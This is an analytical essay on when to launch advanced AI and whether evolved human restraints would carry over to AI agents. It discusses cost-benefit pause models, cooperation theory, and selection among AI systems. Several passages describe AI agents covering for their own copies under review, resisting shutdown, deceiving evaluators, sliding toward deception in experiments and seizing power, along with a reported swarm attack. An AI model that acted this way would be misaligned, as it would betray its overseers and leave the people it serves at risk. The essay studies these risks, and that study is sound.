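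So Jones's percentages are not a reason to hurry. He notes that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a programming error in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile.

### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the decision to wait. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology, which improves by 2% a year, or switch to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have very harmful uses. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and causes damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the new technology. Half of those sectors cannot switch back.

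Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the new technology is safe. The probability that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 13% after ten such years and 8% after twenty. The sectors that could do the least damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

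There are two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster. The first is that the damage from misuse grows with what the technology can do. The second is that fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay now loses only a small share of them. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

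Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage, much as AI developers ignore the hazard externality. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. A simpler rule that keeps the new technology out of high-risk sectors until it has a longer safety record would also help.

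This argument supports slow adoption of AI but not slow development, because the model assumes the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. The model also assumes that society learns simply as time passes, but a hospital may have to try an AI system to find out where it fails. Years without a disaster from today's AI systems are also weak evidence about a catastrophe that only a far more capable system could cause.

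### The best time for people now alive

Bostrom asks what would be best for people who already exist, leaving future generations aside. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If *p* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching whenever

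(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would take a 97% chance of dying today, even if survivors would live long enough to raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 42. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse even a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. When he allows for this dislike of risk, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

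His timing model is more useful, because the real alternative to launching now is often launching later. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom's results include these:

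| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths. If it succeeds quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly.

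The model exaggerates the cost of a short delay, however. To give people an average of 40 more years at a constant death rate, Bostrom sets that rate at 2.5% a year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most of the world's population is not old. When the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula favours at least a short wait only if the risk starts above 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold drops to about 6%. (The correction matters less for waits of several decades, because today's population will age.)

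Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers could learn much more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors, and could use it to help with their safety work. He expects very fast progress on safety for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. If so, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He would also base the launch date on the results of safety tests instead of fixing it in advance.

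Under this plan, a developer would stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing. A company that is ahead could stop until its rivals catch up, but today's leads are short. The plan also assumes, as Fudenberg and Koh's model does, that a system is harmless until it is released. The Hugging Face attack makes that assumption doubtful.

A reader's comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that its calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom accepts that the calculation doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But it does show that a large risk isn't enough to justify a long delay unless there is also reason to think the risk will fall.

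### Does waiting make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. Gan's *value of a month* assumes that a year of research removes about 64% of the danger. At that rate, Bostrom's formula would favour a short wait whenever the risk was above about 2%, even with his high death rate. If research removed only 1% a year, the risk would have to be above 69%. People who agree about the danger today can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect safety research to reduce that danger at different rates.

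What developers do during a delay matters as much as its length. A delay could be worth a great deal if researchers used it to learn to detect deception in a model, but it would be worth nothing if they only waited for a date to pass. Anthropic has transferred staff to safety work, which is a measure of effort, not of how much safer the next model will be.

Waiting can also increase the danger. Bostrom warns that a pause could move development to secret programmes or less careful countries, and that an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden leap when it ended, leaving society little time to adapt. Pausing too early could also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another pause later. These risks are easier to manage in a short pause with a stated purpose than in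 an open-ended one.

If waiting never made AI any safer, the choice would be between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's model, with a 3% discount rate, it is then best to launch at once if the risk is 20%, but never to launch if it is 50% or more.

### Prohibition and scepticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They also argue that humanity would get no second try after losing control of a system more capable than itself. Bostrom reports that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, although they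 seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

If the risk is very high, a long ban is easy to justify. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths but has a 95% chance of killing everyone. During a 20-year ban, people equal to about 15% of today's population would die, but without the ban they would have had a 95% chance of dying in the catastrophe. The ban would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the risk from 95% to just under 94%. If the risk were 10%, the same ban would cause more expected deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely. The case for a long ban would then have to rest on the interests of future generations, or on doubt that AI would prevent so many deaths. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the ban would break even by lowering the risk from 10% to about 8.6%.

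A permanent ban, like the one in Casar and Sanders's bill, is harder to defend because it gives up the benefits forever. Jones's second model is a reasonable test of such a ban because the choice in it is between using AI and never using it. With γ at 2, a permanent ban makes sense if developers could never bring the risk below 4.9%, or below 29% if AI would halve the death rate. Today's failures are only weak evidence that no future safety research could bring the risk that low.

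Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary. He argues that evolution did not shape machines to fight for survival, so they have no reason to want people dead. He also complains that those who predict extinction offer no way to test the prediction. Probabilities of extinction do rest on judgment, and Jones admits that he made up his yearly risks of 1% and 2%.

But the largest benefits are also untested. Nobody has seen a century of progress in ten years or a drug that lets people live to 1,400. Anyone who ignores all speculative claims should ignore these too and count only the more modest gains from improving today's tools. A sceptic can still consistently reject a delay. If the risk is 0.1%, a year of work that halves it lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the 0.075 needed to justify the delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and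 that a year's work would cut it by a tenth should accept the same delay, because the risk would fall by 0.5 points.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it?

Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. People also differ in how much they would gain. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

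In Jones's model, the richer people are, the less risk they should accept. With γ at 2 and growth of 10% a year, an American with average consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%. By this measure, the wealthy executives who decide how fast to build AI should be among the most cautious people in the world. But they also stand to gain commercially if their company wins, and Binder finds that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

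Faster AI development would help the poor only if the benefits reached them, and Amodei says that sharing those benefits fairly will take deliberate effort. Even if developers never paused, a 70-year-old woman in a poor country might die before a new treatment became available there, whereas a catastrophe would affect her immediately.

A person may have good reason to accept the gamble of AI development and still not have agreed to it. Doctors need a patient's consent even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. But a delay also harms people without their consent. A man with a fatal illness might take a 10% risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked him whether he is willing to wait. Children and future generations can't consent to either the risk or the delay.

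No policy can therefore win unanimous consent. Governments face this problem with every large public risk and deal with it, imperfectly, through elections, laws and public debate. A company that decides alone has no such authority over the people it endangers, and it profits from one of the options. This is a stronger argument for a public decision about speed than for any particular speed. Voters could also end a delay after a year, though too late for people who had died in the meantime, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

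## Would the restraints that evolved in humans work in artificial agents?

Developers would need less time for safety work if a very capable AI agent held back from harming people for the same reasons most people do. Evolutionary biology explains fairly well what those reasons are and when each one works.

Biologists had to explain cooperation because it looks like a losing strategy. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who bears a cost, *c*, so that another individual receives a benefit, *b*. Both are measured in fitness, which is success in leaving offspring or, where behaviour spreads by learning, imitators. A defector bears no cost and helps nobody. If everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, defectors receive as much help as cooperators without bearing the cost of giving it. They multiply until no cooperators are left,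 although a population of only cooperators would have the highest average fitness.

Nowak reviews five mechanisms that can prevent this and gives a condition for each:

| Mechanism | Condition | With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness > *c*/*b* | Helping a brother pays, but helping a cousin doesn't |
| Direct reciprocity | Chance of meeting again > *c*/*b* | The chance must be above one in three |
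| Reputation (indirect reciprocity) | Chance of knowing the other's reputation > *c*/*b* | The chance must be above one in three |
| Networks | *b*/*c* > average number of neighbours | Each individual must have fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + (group size/number of groups) | The group size must be less than twice the number of groups |

These conditions describe what selection favours over many generations. A mother feeds her baby without first calculating how closely they are related. An AI agent could therefore behave well when a condition fails, because it learned good habits in training, or behave badly when the condition holds, because it was never selected for cooperation.

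### Kinship and copies

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers, the rescue would save as many copies of the gene, on average, as his death would lose.

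People and AI agents share no ancestry, so their relatedness is 0 and the condition fails however large the benefit. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows. But kinship doesn't explain why people are decent to strangers either. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that human cooperation extends well beyond families, although kinship remains an important predictor of who helps whom.

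Kinship could matter much more among AI agents, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of one model. The closest equivalent of their relatedness is 1, so *b* only has to exceed *c*, whereas for brothers it has to exceed 2*c*. Selection could then favour a copy that gives up anything, including its own existence, whenever other copies gain even slightly more than it loses.

Selection would favor copies of a model that help each other only if that help leads to more copies of the model. Suppose a company uses one copy to review another's work. A model whose copies overlook each other's mistakes might get better ratings than a stricter model and replace it, so a habit of covering for copies could spread. But if two customers each hire a copy to negotiate against the other, a copy that goes easy on its opponent will lose its customer money, and the customer may switch to another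 model. So copies may cooperate closely in one job and compete in the next, but their kinship doesn't give them a reason to be kind to people in either case.

### When one side needs the other less

Unrelated individuals can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, in which a player helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

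If each favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3, two tit-for-tat players each gain 3 − 1 = 2 points per round. A cheat who accepts the first favour and returns nothing gains 3 points, then gets no more help. If the chance of another round is always *w*, the players meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. When *w* is one in three, they meet 1.5 times on average, so a cooperator gains an average of 1.5 × 2 = 3 points, the same as the cheat. When *w* is higher, the cooperator gains more.

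If the benefit is only 1.1, a player gains 0.1 from each round of cooperation, while a cheat gains 1.1. The players need to meet an average of 11 times for the gains from cooperation to match that, so the chance of meeting again must be above about 91%. If the benefit is below 1, cooperating players lose from every exchange, so they have no reason to cooperate even if they are certain to keep meeting forever.

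Nowak stresses that both individuals must be able to help, at a cost lower than the benefit to the other. To see what happens as an AI agent outgrows people, suppose its help costs it 1 and is always worth 3 to a person. The person's help becomes less and less valuable to the agent:

| Value of the person's help to the agent | Chance of meeting again that the agent needs | Average number of meetings |
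|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 11 |
| 1 or less | No chance is high enough | Does not apply |

The person's gain does not affect the agent's decision. Even if the agent's help were worth 300 to the person, perhaps because it was keeping them alive, the agent would gain nothing from helping once the person's help was worth less than 1 to the agent.

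The change could also come with little warning. An agent that has a 99% chance of dealing with the same person again does best to cooperate until the value of that person's help falls to about 1.01. The person could go from very useful to barely useful without the agent treating them any differently. Years of good relations would then be poor evidence of what the agent would do if the value fell a little further.

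These are also minimum conditions. They ensure that a population of tit-for-tat players can resist a few cheats, but cooperation is harder to start among cheats. Nowak's stricter condition, under which selection favours the spread of a single tit-for-tat player among cheats, requires a 60% chance of meeting again when the benefit is 3, and about 97% when it is 1.1.

Economists might expect people to be able to trade with an AI agent that is better than they are at everything, but the agent would have no use for their labour if it could run another copy of itself for less than they charge. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires one because an hour spent typing is an hour away from surgery, and she can't copy herself. People also own things that AI agents need, including power stations and data centres, and could offer more of them as their labour lost value. But an agent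 has a reason to pay for these only if it can't take them.

Reciprocity is more promising among AI agents of similar ability, which may deal with one another thousands of times a day. But they would have to remember who did what. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) found in simulations that direct reciprocity beat strategies based on reputation as long as players had no memory constraints. When their memory was flawed, reputation could sustain cooperation instead. An agent that starts each job with no record of the last one would need something like reputation.

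### Reputation, and who counts as good

People help strangers who will never return the favor partly because others hear about it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money, since a good name earned by helping one person can bring help from another. Relying on reputation takes a lot of brainpower, because people must follow the dealings of a whole group. He thinks reputation played a decisive role in the evolution of human intelligence and language, and that it led to morality and social norms.

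Information about an AI agent's behavior could spread easily. A company can record everything an agent does, and one copy's misconduct can damage the reputation of every other copy. However, an agent with internet access might escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. More fundamentally, reputation restrains an agent only if it needs future help from those who know about its past. At present, reputation works mainly through the company, which loses customers when its model behaves badly.

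A community's standards also determine whom reputation protects. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled which norms evolve when groups compete and individuals judge one another. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to anyone who helps a good individual or refuses to help a bad one, and a bad reputation to anyone who does the opposite.

AI agents that adopted this norm could be scrupulously honest with one another and still treat people terribly. This could happen if they kept records only of how agents treat each other, because cheating a person would then not harm an agent's reputation. If the agents classed people as bad, perhaps for shutting agents down, helping a person could even damage an agent's reputation.

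Networks can exclude people in a similar way. Cooperators can survive among defectors by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another, but only if each has just a few neighbours. A customer-service agent that deals with a million people is far from meeting that condition, but a small team of agents that work only with one another could meet it.

### Loyalty to the group

Nowak's model of group selection has competition at two levels. Within a group, defectors do better than cooperators. But groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each time a group splits, another dies out. Cooperation can win when there are many small groups. With 100 groups of up to 10 members, the benefit must be at least 1.1 times the cost. With 10 groups of up to 100 members, it must be 11 times the cost. (The formula assumes that groups rarely split and that differences in fitness are small.)

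Companies are a kind of group, and competition between them could favour AI agents that cooperate with people if companies whose people and agents work well together outperform their rivals. Hendrycks expects this to last only while people contribute something, because once they mainly slow things down, a company run entirely by AIs would outperform a mixed one.

Group selection might not make agents cooperate with one another either. If a few companies each ran millions of competing agents, the groups would be far too large and too few for it to favor cooperation. Copies of one model wouldn't need group selection to cooperate, since they already count as close kin.

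Where group selection does work, it favours loyalty to the group rather than general kindness. Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. In Amodei's account, members of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face sacrificed themselves for its success. This is uncomfortably similar, although one incident can't show what caused that behaviour.

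### Punishment and the balance of power

In many animal societies, the strongest individual takes what it wants. Among capuchin monkeys, the dominant male eats first and chooses his mates. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whose work Hendrycks draws on, thinks early humans escaped this by banding together against would-be tyrants. Weapons helped, because they let a weak person kill a strong one. Courts and police forces similarly restrain people who would dominate others.

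Punishment deters someone only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. A thief who can steal 10 units with a 5% chance of being caught must face a penalty of more than 200 units. A group can impose that penalty only if it is stronger than the thief, so deterrence requires that no individual be as strong as everyone else combined. Human bodies and brains are similar enough that this is nearly always true. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and a few neighbours can overpower him.

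Rulers are an exception because they command other people's strength. But a dictator still needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will collect taxes, and sometimes they refuse. An AI that could do all those jobs would remove this restraint, whether a human ruler controlled the AI or the AI acted for itself.

It is also unclear how to punish an AI agent. It has no body to imprison, and a fine punishes it only if it wants the money. The threat of being shut down can deter an agent that wants to keep running, but such an agent also has a reason to prevent the shutdown. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down is easier to stop, but the threat won't deter it. For now, governments can instead punish the company responsible for the agent. This gives the company a reason to control its agents, but it helps only as long as the company is able to control them.

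Hendrycks suggests that a coalition of cooperative AIs might stop any single AI from seizing power. He acknowledges that this would fail if one AI became stronger than the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the coalition turned against people.

### Empathy and guilt

Reciprocity, reputation and punishment give people reasons to behave well towards those who can help or hurt them, but empathy can also protect someone who can do neither. Suppose helping gives another person a benefit *b* and the helper loses *c*. If the helper gives the other's welfare a weight *a* compared with their own, they will help whenever *a* × *b* > *c*. With a benefit of 3 and a loss of 1, any weight above one third is enough. This condition has the same form as the one for kin selection, but *a* depends on what the helper cares about rather than on shared genes, and the other's power does not matter.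 Parents care for babies who could not force them to, and people stop to rescue injured dogs.

So empathy is the restraint most likely to survive if AI becomes much more capable than people. Guilt works in a similar way, since people can feel it about things nobody else will ever discover. But Boehm thinks the human conscience evolved because it kept people from doing things that others would punish. On that account, rough equality of power helped create a motive that now restrains people even when power is unequal. An AI agent has no such evolutionary history, so it will have concern for others only if its training supplies it, for example through human writing or a deliberate effort by its developers. It could also come to care about other agents but not people.

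Could a very intelligent agent work out for itself that harming people is wrong? Hendrycks thinks that anyone who relies on this needs three things to be true:

1. Moral claims can be true, and reason can discover which ones are.
2. The true ones are good for people when an AI applies them.
3. An AI that knows them acts on them.

Someone who thought the three claims were independent and each 80% likely to be true would be only 51% confident that all three were true. The second claim is less obvious than it sounds, because an AI that concluded it should maximise the total pleasure in the world might replace people with digital minds that could experience the same pleasure using fewer resources.

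### How well do these restraints work in people?

Human empathy is much weaker towards outsiders. People who were tender with their own children have run slave plantations and death camps. They were capable of empathy and could understand their victims, but they gave the victims' welfare almost no weight. Reputation often made things worse, because their neighbours admired cruelty to outsiders and despised anyone who objected.

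Psychopaths are closer to the non-social intelligence described at the start. They can often tell what other people feel and use that to manipulate them, but they feel little empathy or guilt. They show that intelligence does not automatically produce concern for others. Many still stay out of prison, presumably because they need other people and want to avoid punishment. A society can tolerate some members who lack internal restraints as long as they are no more powerful than anyone else.

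Absolute rulers have often murdered their rivals, their critics and sometimes their relatives. This may be partly because power removes external restraints, and partly because ruthless people are better at getting power. It is hard to tell from the historical record how much each contributes. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that an AI with human-like restraints would be safe if it had complete control.

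People's treatment of animals is perhaps the closest comparison, because animals can't reciprocate, complain or take revenge. People have laws against cruelty and spend money protecting gorillas, but they also confine and kill enormous numbers of farm animals for food they could do without. They feel empathy for the powerless, but often don't act on it when that would mean giving up something they want.

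### Would competition make AI agents selfish?

AI agents may fail to evolve restraint, and Hendrycks argues that they may also evolve traits that make it more necessary. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds leave more successors than others, so it can happen without DNA. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies offer different models, base new ones on old ones and drop the ones that sell badly.

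Competition between companies and between armies determines which traits spread. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told never to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes get better results, and a company that refuses to use it may lose to one that does. An agent will also stay in use longer if it makes itself hard to switch off or appears more useful than it is. He calls this selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it, as when a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest.

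A small advantage can be enough for agents that bend the rules to outnumber honest ones. Suppose the rule-bending agents start as 1% of the population and attract 5% more users per generation. They will be in the majority after 95 generations, which takes nearly eight years if there is a new generation every month and about three months if there is one every day.

Hendrycks accepts that altruistic AIs might be the most successful, or that people might always control which AIs succeed. He considers both unlikely unless people work to counteract selection, and he expects selection pressure to be greatest if AIs change quickly and competition is intense.

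### Wolves and dogs

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) accepts that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But so does dog breeding. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet dogs are much gentler than wolves, because when dogs attack people, breeders kill them or stop them from reproducing. Blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce, tends to produce selfish creatures. When somebody does choose, the outcome depends on what they want.

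By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, rather than leaving them to compete for survival in the wild. People also mostly want AI systems that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no good reason to expect competition between companies to produce AIs that seek dominance.

Developers could act as breeders in the earlier example. If agents that bend the rules attract 5% more users per generation, developers can stop their spread by finding and withdrawing just under 5% of them each generation. If the advantage is 50%, they must find and withdraw a third. So Hendrycks and his critics disagree largely about how much bad behaviour helps agents spread, how much of it developers can detect, and whether developers will remove it when it makes money.

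On the last question, Boudry and Friederich offer two encouraging examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because an airline with a bad safety record can lose its passengers and go out of business. Nuclear power, which is strictly regulated, has become safer too. But airlines are also strictly regulated, and their customers risk their own lives when they fly. AI developers face weaker pressure from both regulators and customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators would struggle to foresee every danger, and that developers don't understand how their models work inside.

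They reply that breeders didn't understand genetics either, and still chose which animals and plants to keep. This is true, but some potato varieties turned poisonous because breeders could not see what else they had changed, so the example is not entirely reassuring.

Docility doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for killing. A perfectly obedient guard dog is gentle with its owner and dangerous to everyone else. Selection for obedience could likewise produce AI systems that are aligned with their owners but lack social restraint.

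*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, as Boudry and Friederich do, against the fear of dominant machines, because companies select AI for usefulness. It warns instead that a sycophantic chatbot can make a person's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions more extreme by confirming them.

Domestication can also leave the instinct for self-preservation intact. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, notes that cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He wants AI systems without this instinct. Developers may find that easier to achieve than farmers did, since AI systems did not start out as wild animals.

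### What if the animals can fool the breeder?

Unlike a dog, an intelligent agent might know what its breeder is selecting for, and could behave well only until it had been selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes its own conclusion. If deception evolved gradually, developers would also have many generations to notice it and select against it. They don't rule out other catastrophes caused by deceptive AI, but say those would not result from natural selection.

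However, deception can evolve without a selfish motive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that vary separately in real capability and in skill at manipulating their evaluators. Both traits add to an AI's success, and deceptive AIs are as likely as honest ones to design capable successors. Under these assumptions, evolution increases both traits. The AIs need no plan or wish to survive, because higher ratings are enough to produce more successors like them. The paper suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, which could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, although AIs could still find ways to cheat the tests.

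Recent experiments give Hendrycks some support. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let six language-model agents revise their strategies through repeated competition in 50 scenarios. When the researchers did not steer them, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still succeed. Deceptive strategies also transferred better between tasks than honest ones. One agent began to win bids although its abilities had not changed, and agents increasingly made excuses for their own dishonesty. But the competition rewarded success and did not select for honesty, so Boudry and Friederich would expect this result, as they would from a careless breeder. The experiments do not show whether real companies would select more carefully.

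*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the comparison to dogs. Its AI agents evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. This can happen when two traits share a cause, because selecting for one also selects for the other. A company that selected sales agents for persuasiveness might also get agents that lie, if the same habits produced both traits. The researchers designed their market to demonstrate this effect, so the experiment shows that a developer could breed a trait nobody wanted, much as the potato growers did, but not how common this is.

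### Where the two sides agree

AIs "go feral" when they reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if such AIs competed for computing power and money over many generations, the survivors could well be selfish, seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry says that reading Hendrycks made him take this danger more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about evolution but remained worried about other ways AI could cause disaster.

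One such route is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls the assumptions behind this argument contested and finds it strange that people worry about it more than about evolution, which has certainly produced selfish creatures. But he and Friederich don't try to refute the argument in their paper, so someone could accept what they say about dogs and still fear a machine with the wrong goal.

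AI systems could also leave human control without entering a Darwinian struggle. Boudry and Friederich think that if AI systems designed their own successors, they would do so with foresight, so the selection would not be blind. That makes Hendrycks's particular argument less likely to apply. But humans would no longer be doing the selecting, and the traits of each new generation would depend on the previous generation's goals.

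## Does a system that teaches itself keep the restraints found in human behaviour?

A language model might behave decently without having evolved or been bred to, because it learns from the writing of people who mostly behave decently. But developers also train their models by trial and error, which can remove good habits as easily as it adds skills.

A company that wants an AI agent to collect unpaid bills could train it to imitate letters its staff have written. If 2% of those letters contain a threat, the agent will threaten about 2% of debtors. It will also copy the staff's habit of giving recently widowed customers more time, even if this costs the company money.

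The company could instead use reinforcement learning and reward the agent for the money it brings in. If a threat brings in £60 on average and a polite letter £50, training will push the agent towards threatening everybody. The company might then deduct £200 from the reward whenever a debtor complains. If one in ten threatened debtors complains, the average reward for a threat falls to £60 − £20 = £40, so the agent earns more by being polite. But if the agent can tell which debtors never complain, it still earns more by threatening them.

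Imitation can therefore preserve a kind habit that the developer never asked for. Under reinforcement learning, such a habit may survive if it doesn't lower the score, but will tend to disappear if it does.

### Systems that learned without human examples

Early versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, studied thousands of games between people. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a version that started with random moves and learned only by playing itself:

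1. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search algorithm used these estimates to look ahead and choose moves.
2. Training then adjusted the network so that it better predicted the chosen moves and the winner.
3. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle began again.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world number one. It also played unconventional moves that it could not have copied from anyone.

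AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can surpass people at a difficult task without learning from their examples. It provides little evidence about restraint, because no move in Go can hurt anyone and winning was what the developers wanted. In their proposal for the next stage of AI, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, acknowledge that such systems never moved from games to open-ended problems in the real world (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*).

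Later systems mixed the two methods. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason through problems by trial and error, without first showing it worked solutions. The Absolute Zero method, also from 2025, had a model write programming problems and then try to solve them.

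| System | What it took from people | What it learned by itself | What determined the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | How to play | Winning |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 proofs to start with | How to find new proofs | A program that checks proofs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A language model pretrained on human text | How to reason at length | Correct answers in the right format |
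| Absolute Zero | A language model pretrained on human text | How to set and solve programming problems | The result of running the code |

Despite the "Zero" in their names, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they began to teach themselves. None of the four systems is a general-purpose agent that learned to deal with people from scratch, so predictions about such an agent rest mainly on reasoning about how the algorithms work.

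### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think AI is about to learn mostly from its own experience. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that no existing text contains discoveries nobody has made yet. Human judgment also limits what a system can learn. If an expert scores a health agent's advice before anyone follows it, the agent cannot learn that a treatment works better than the expert realises.

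They would therefore reward agents for measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks. Agents would also learn continuously over months or years, so they could pursue goals that take that long.

An agent that pursued just one of these measures would be hard to steer. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could set the reward by combining measures to suit the user's goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. They hope a little human feedback could guide much independent learning and correct mistakes in the agent's goals. They present this as a sketch and say other approaches may work.

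Silver and Sutton expect experience to "ultimately dwarf" the human data used in today's systems. That is a reason to worry if a model's restraint comes from human data.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns as the brain does, agrees that the most powerful systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence, or ASI, would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. His argument has five steps:

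1. An AI that can build up a company over many years or invent a new science is not acting at random. Some process must be finding the right actions.
2. Only two processes work well enough. An AI can copy skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about a result it wants.
3. Language models get their abilities almost entirely from copying, and they behave tolerably because most people do.
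4. Search produces ruthless behaviour unless the designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how.
5. Only search can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so a superintelligence will depend on it.

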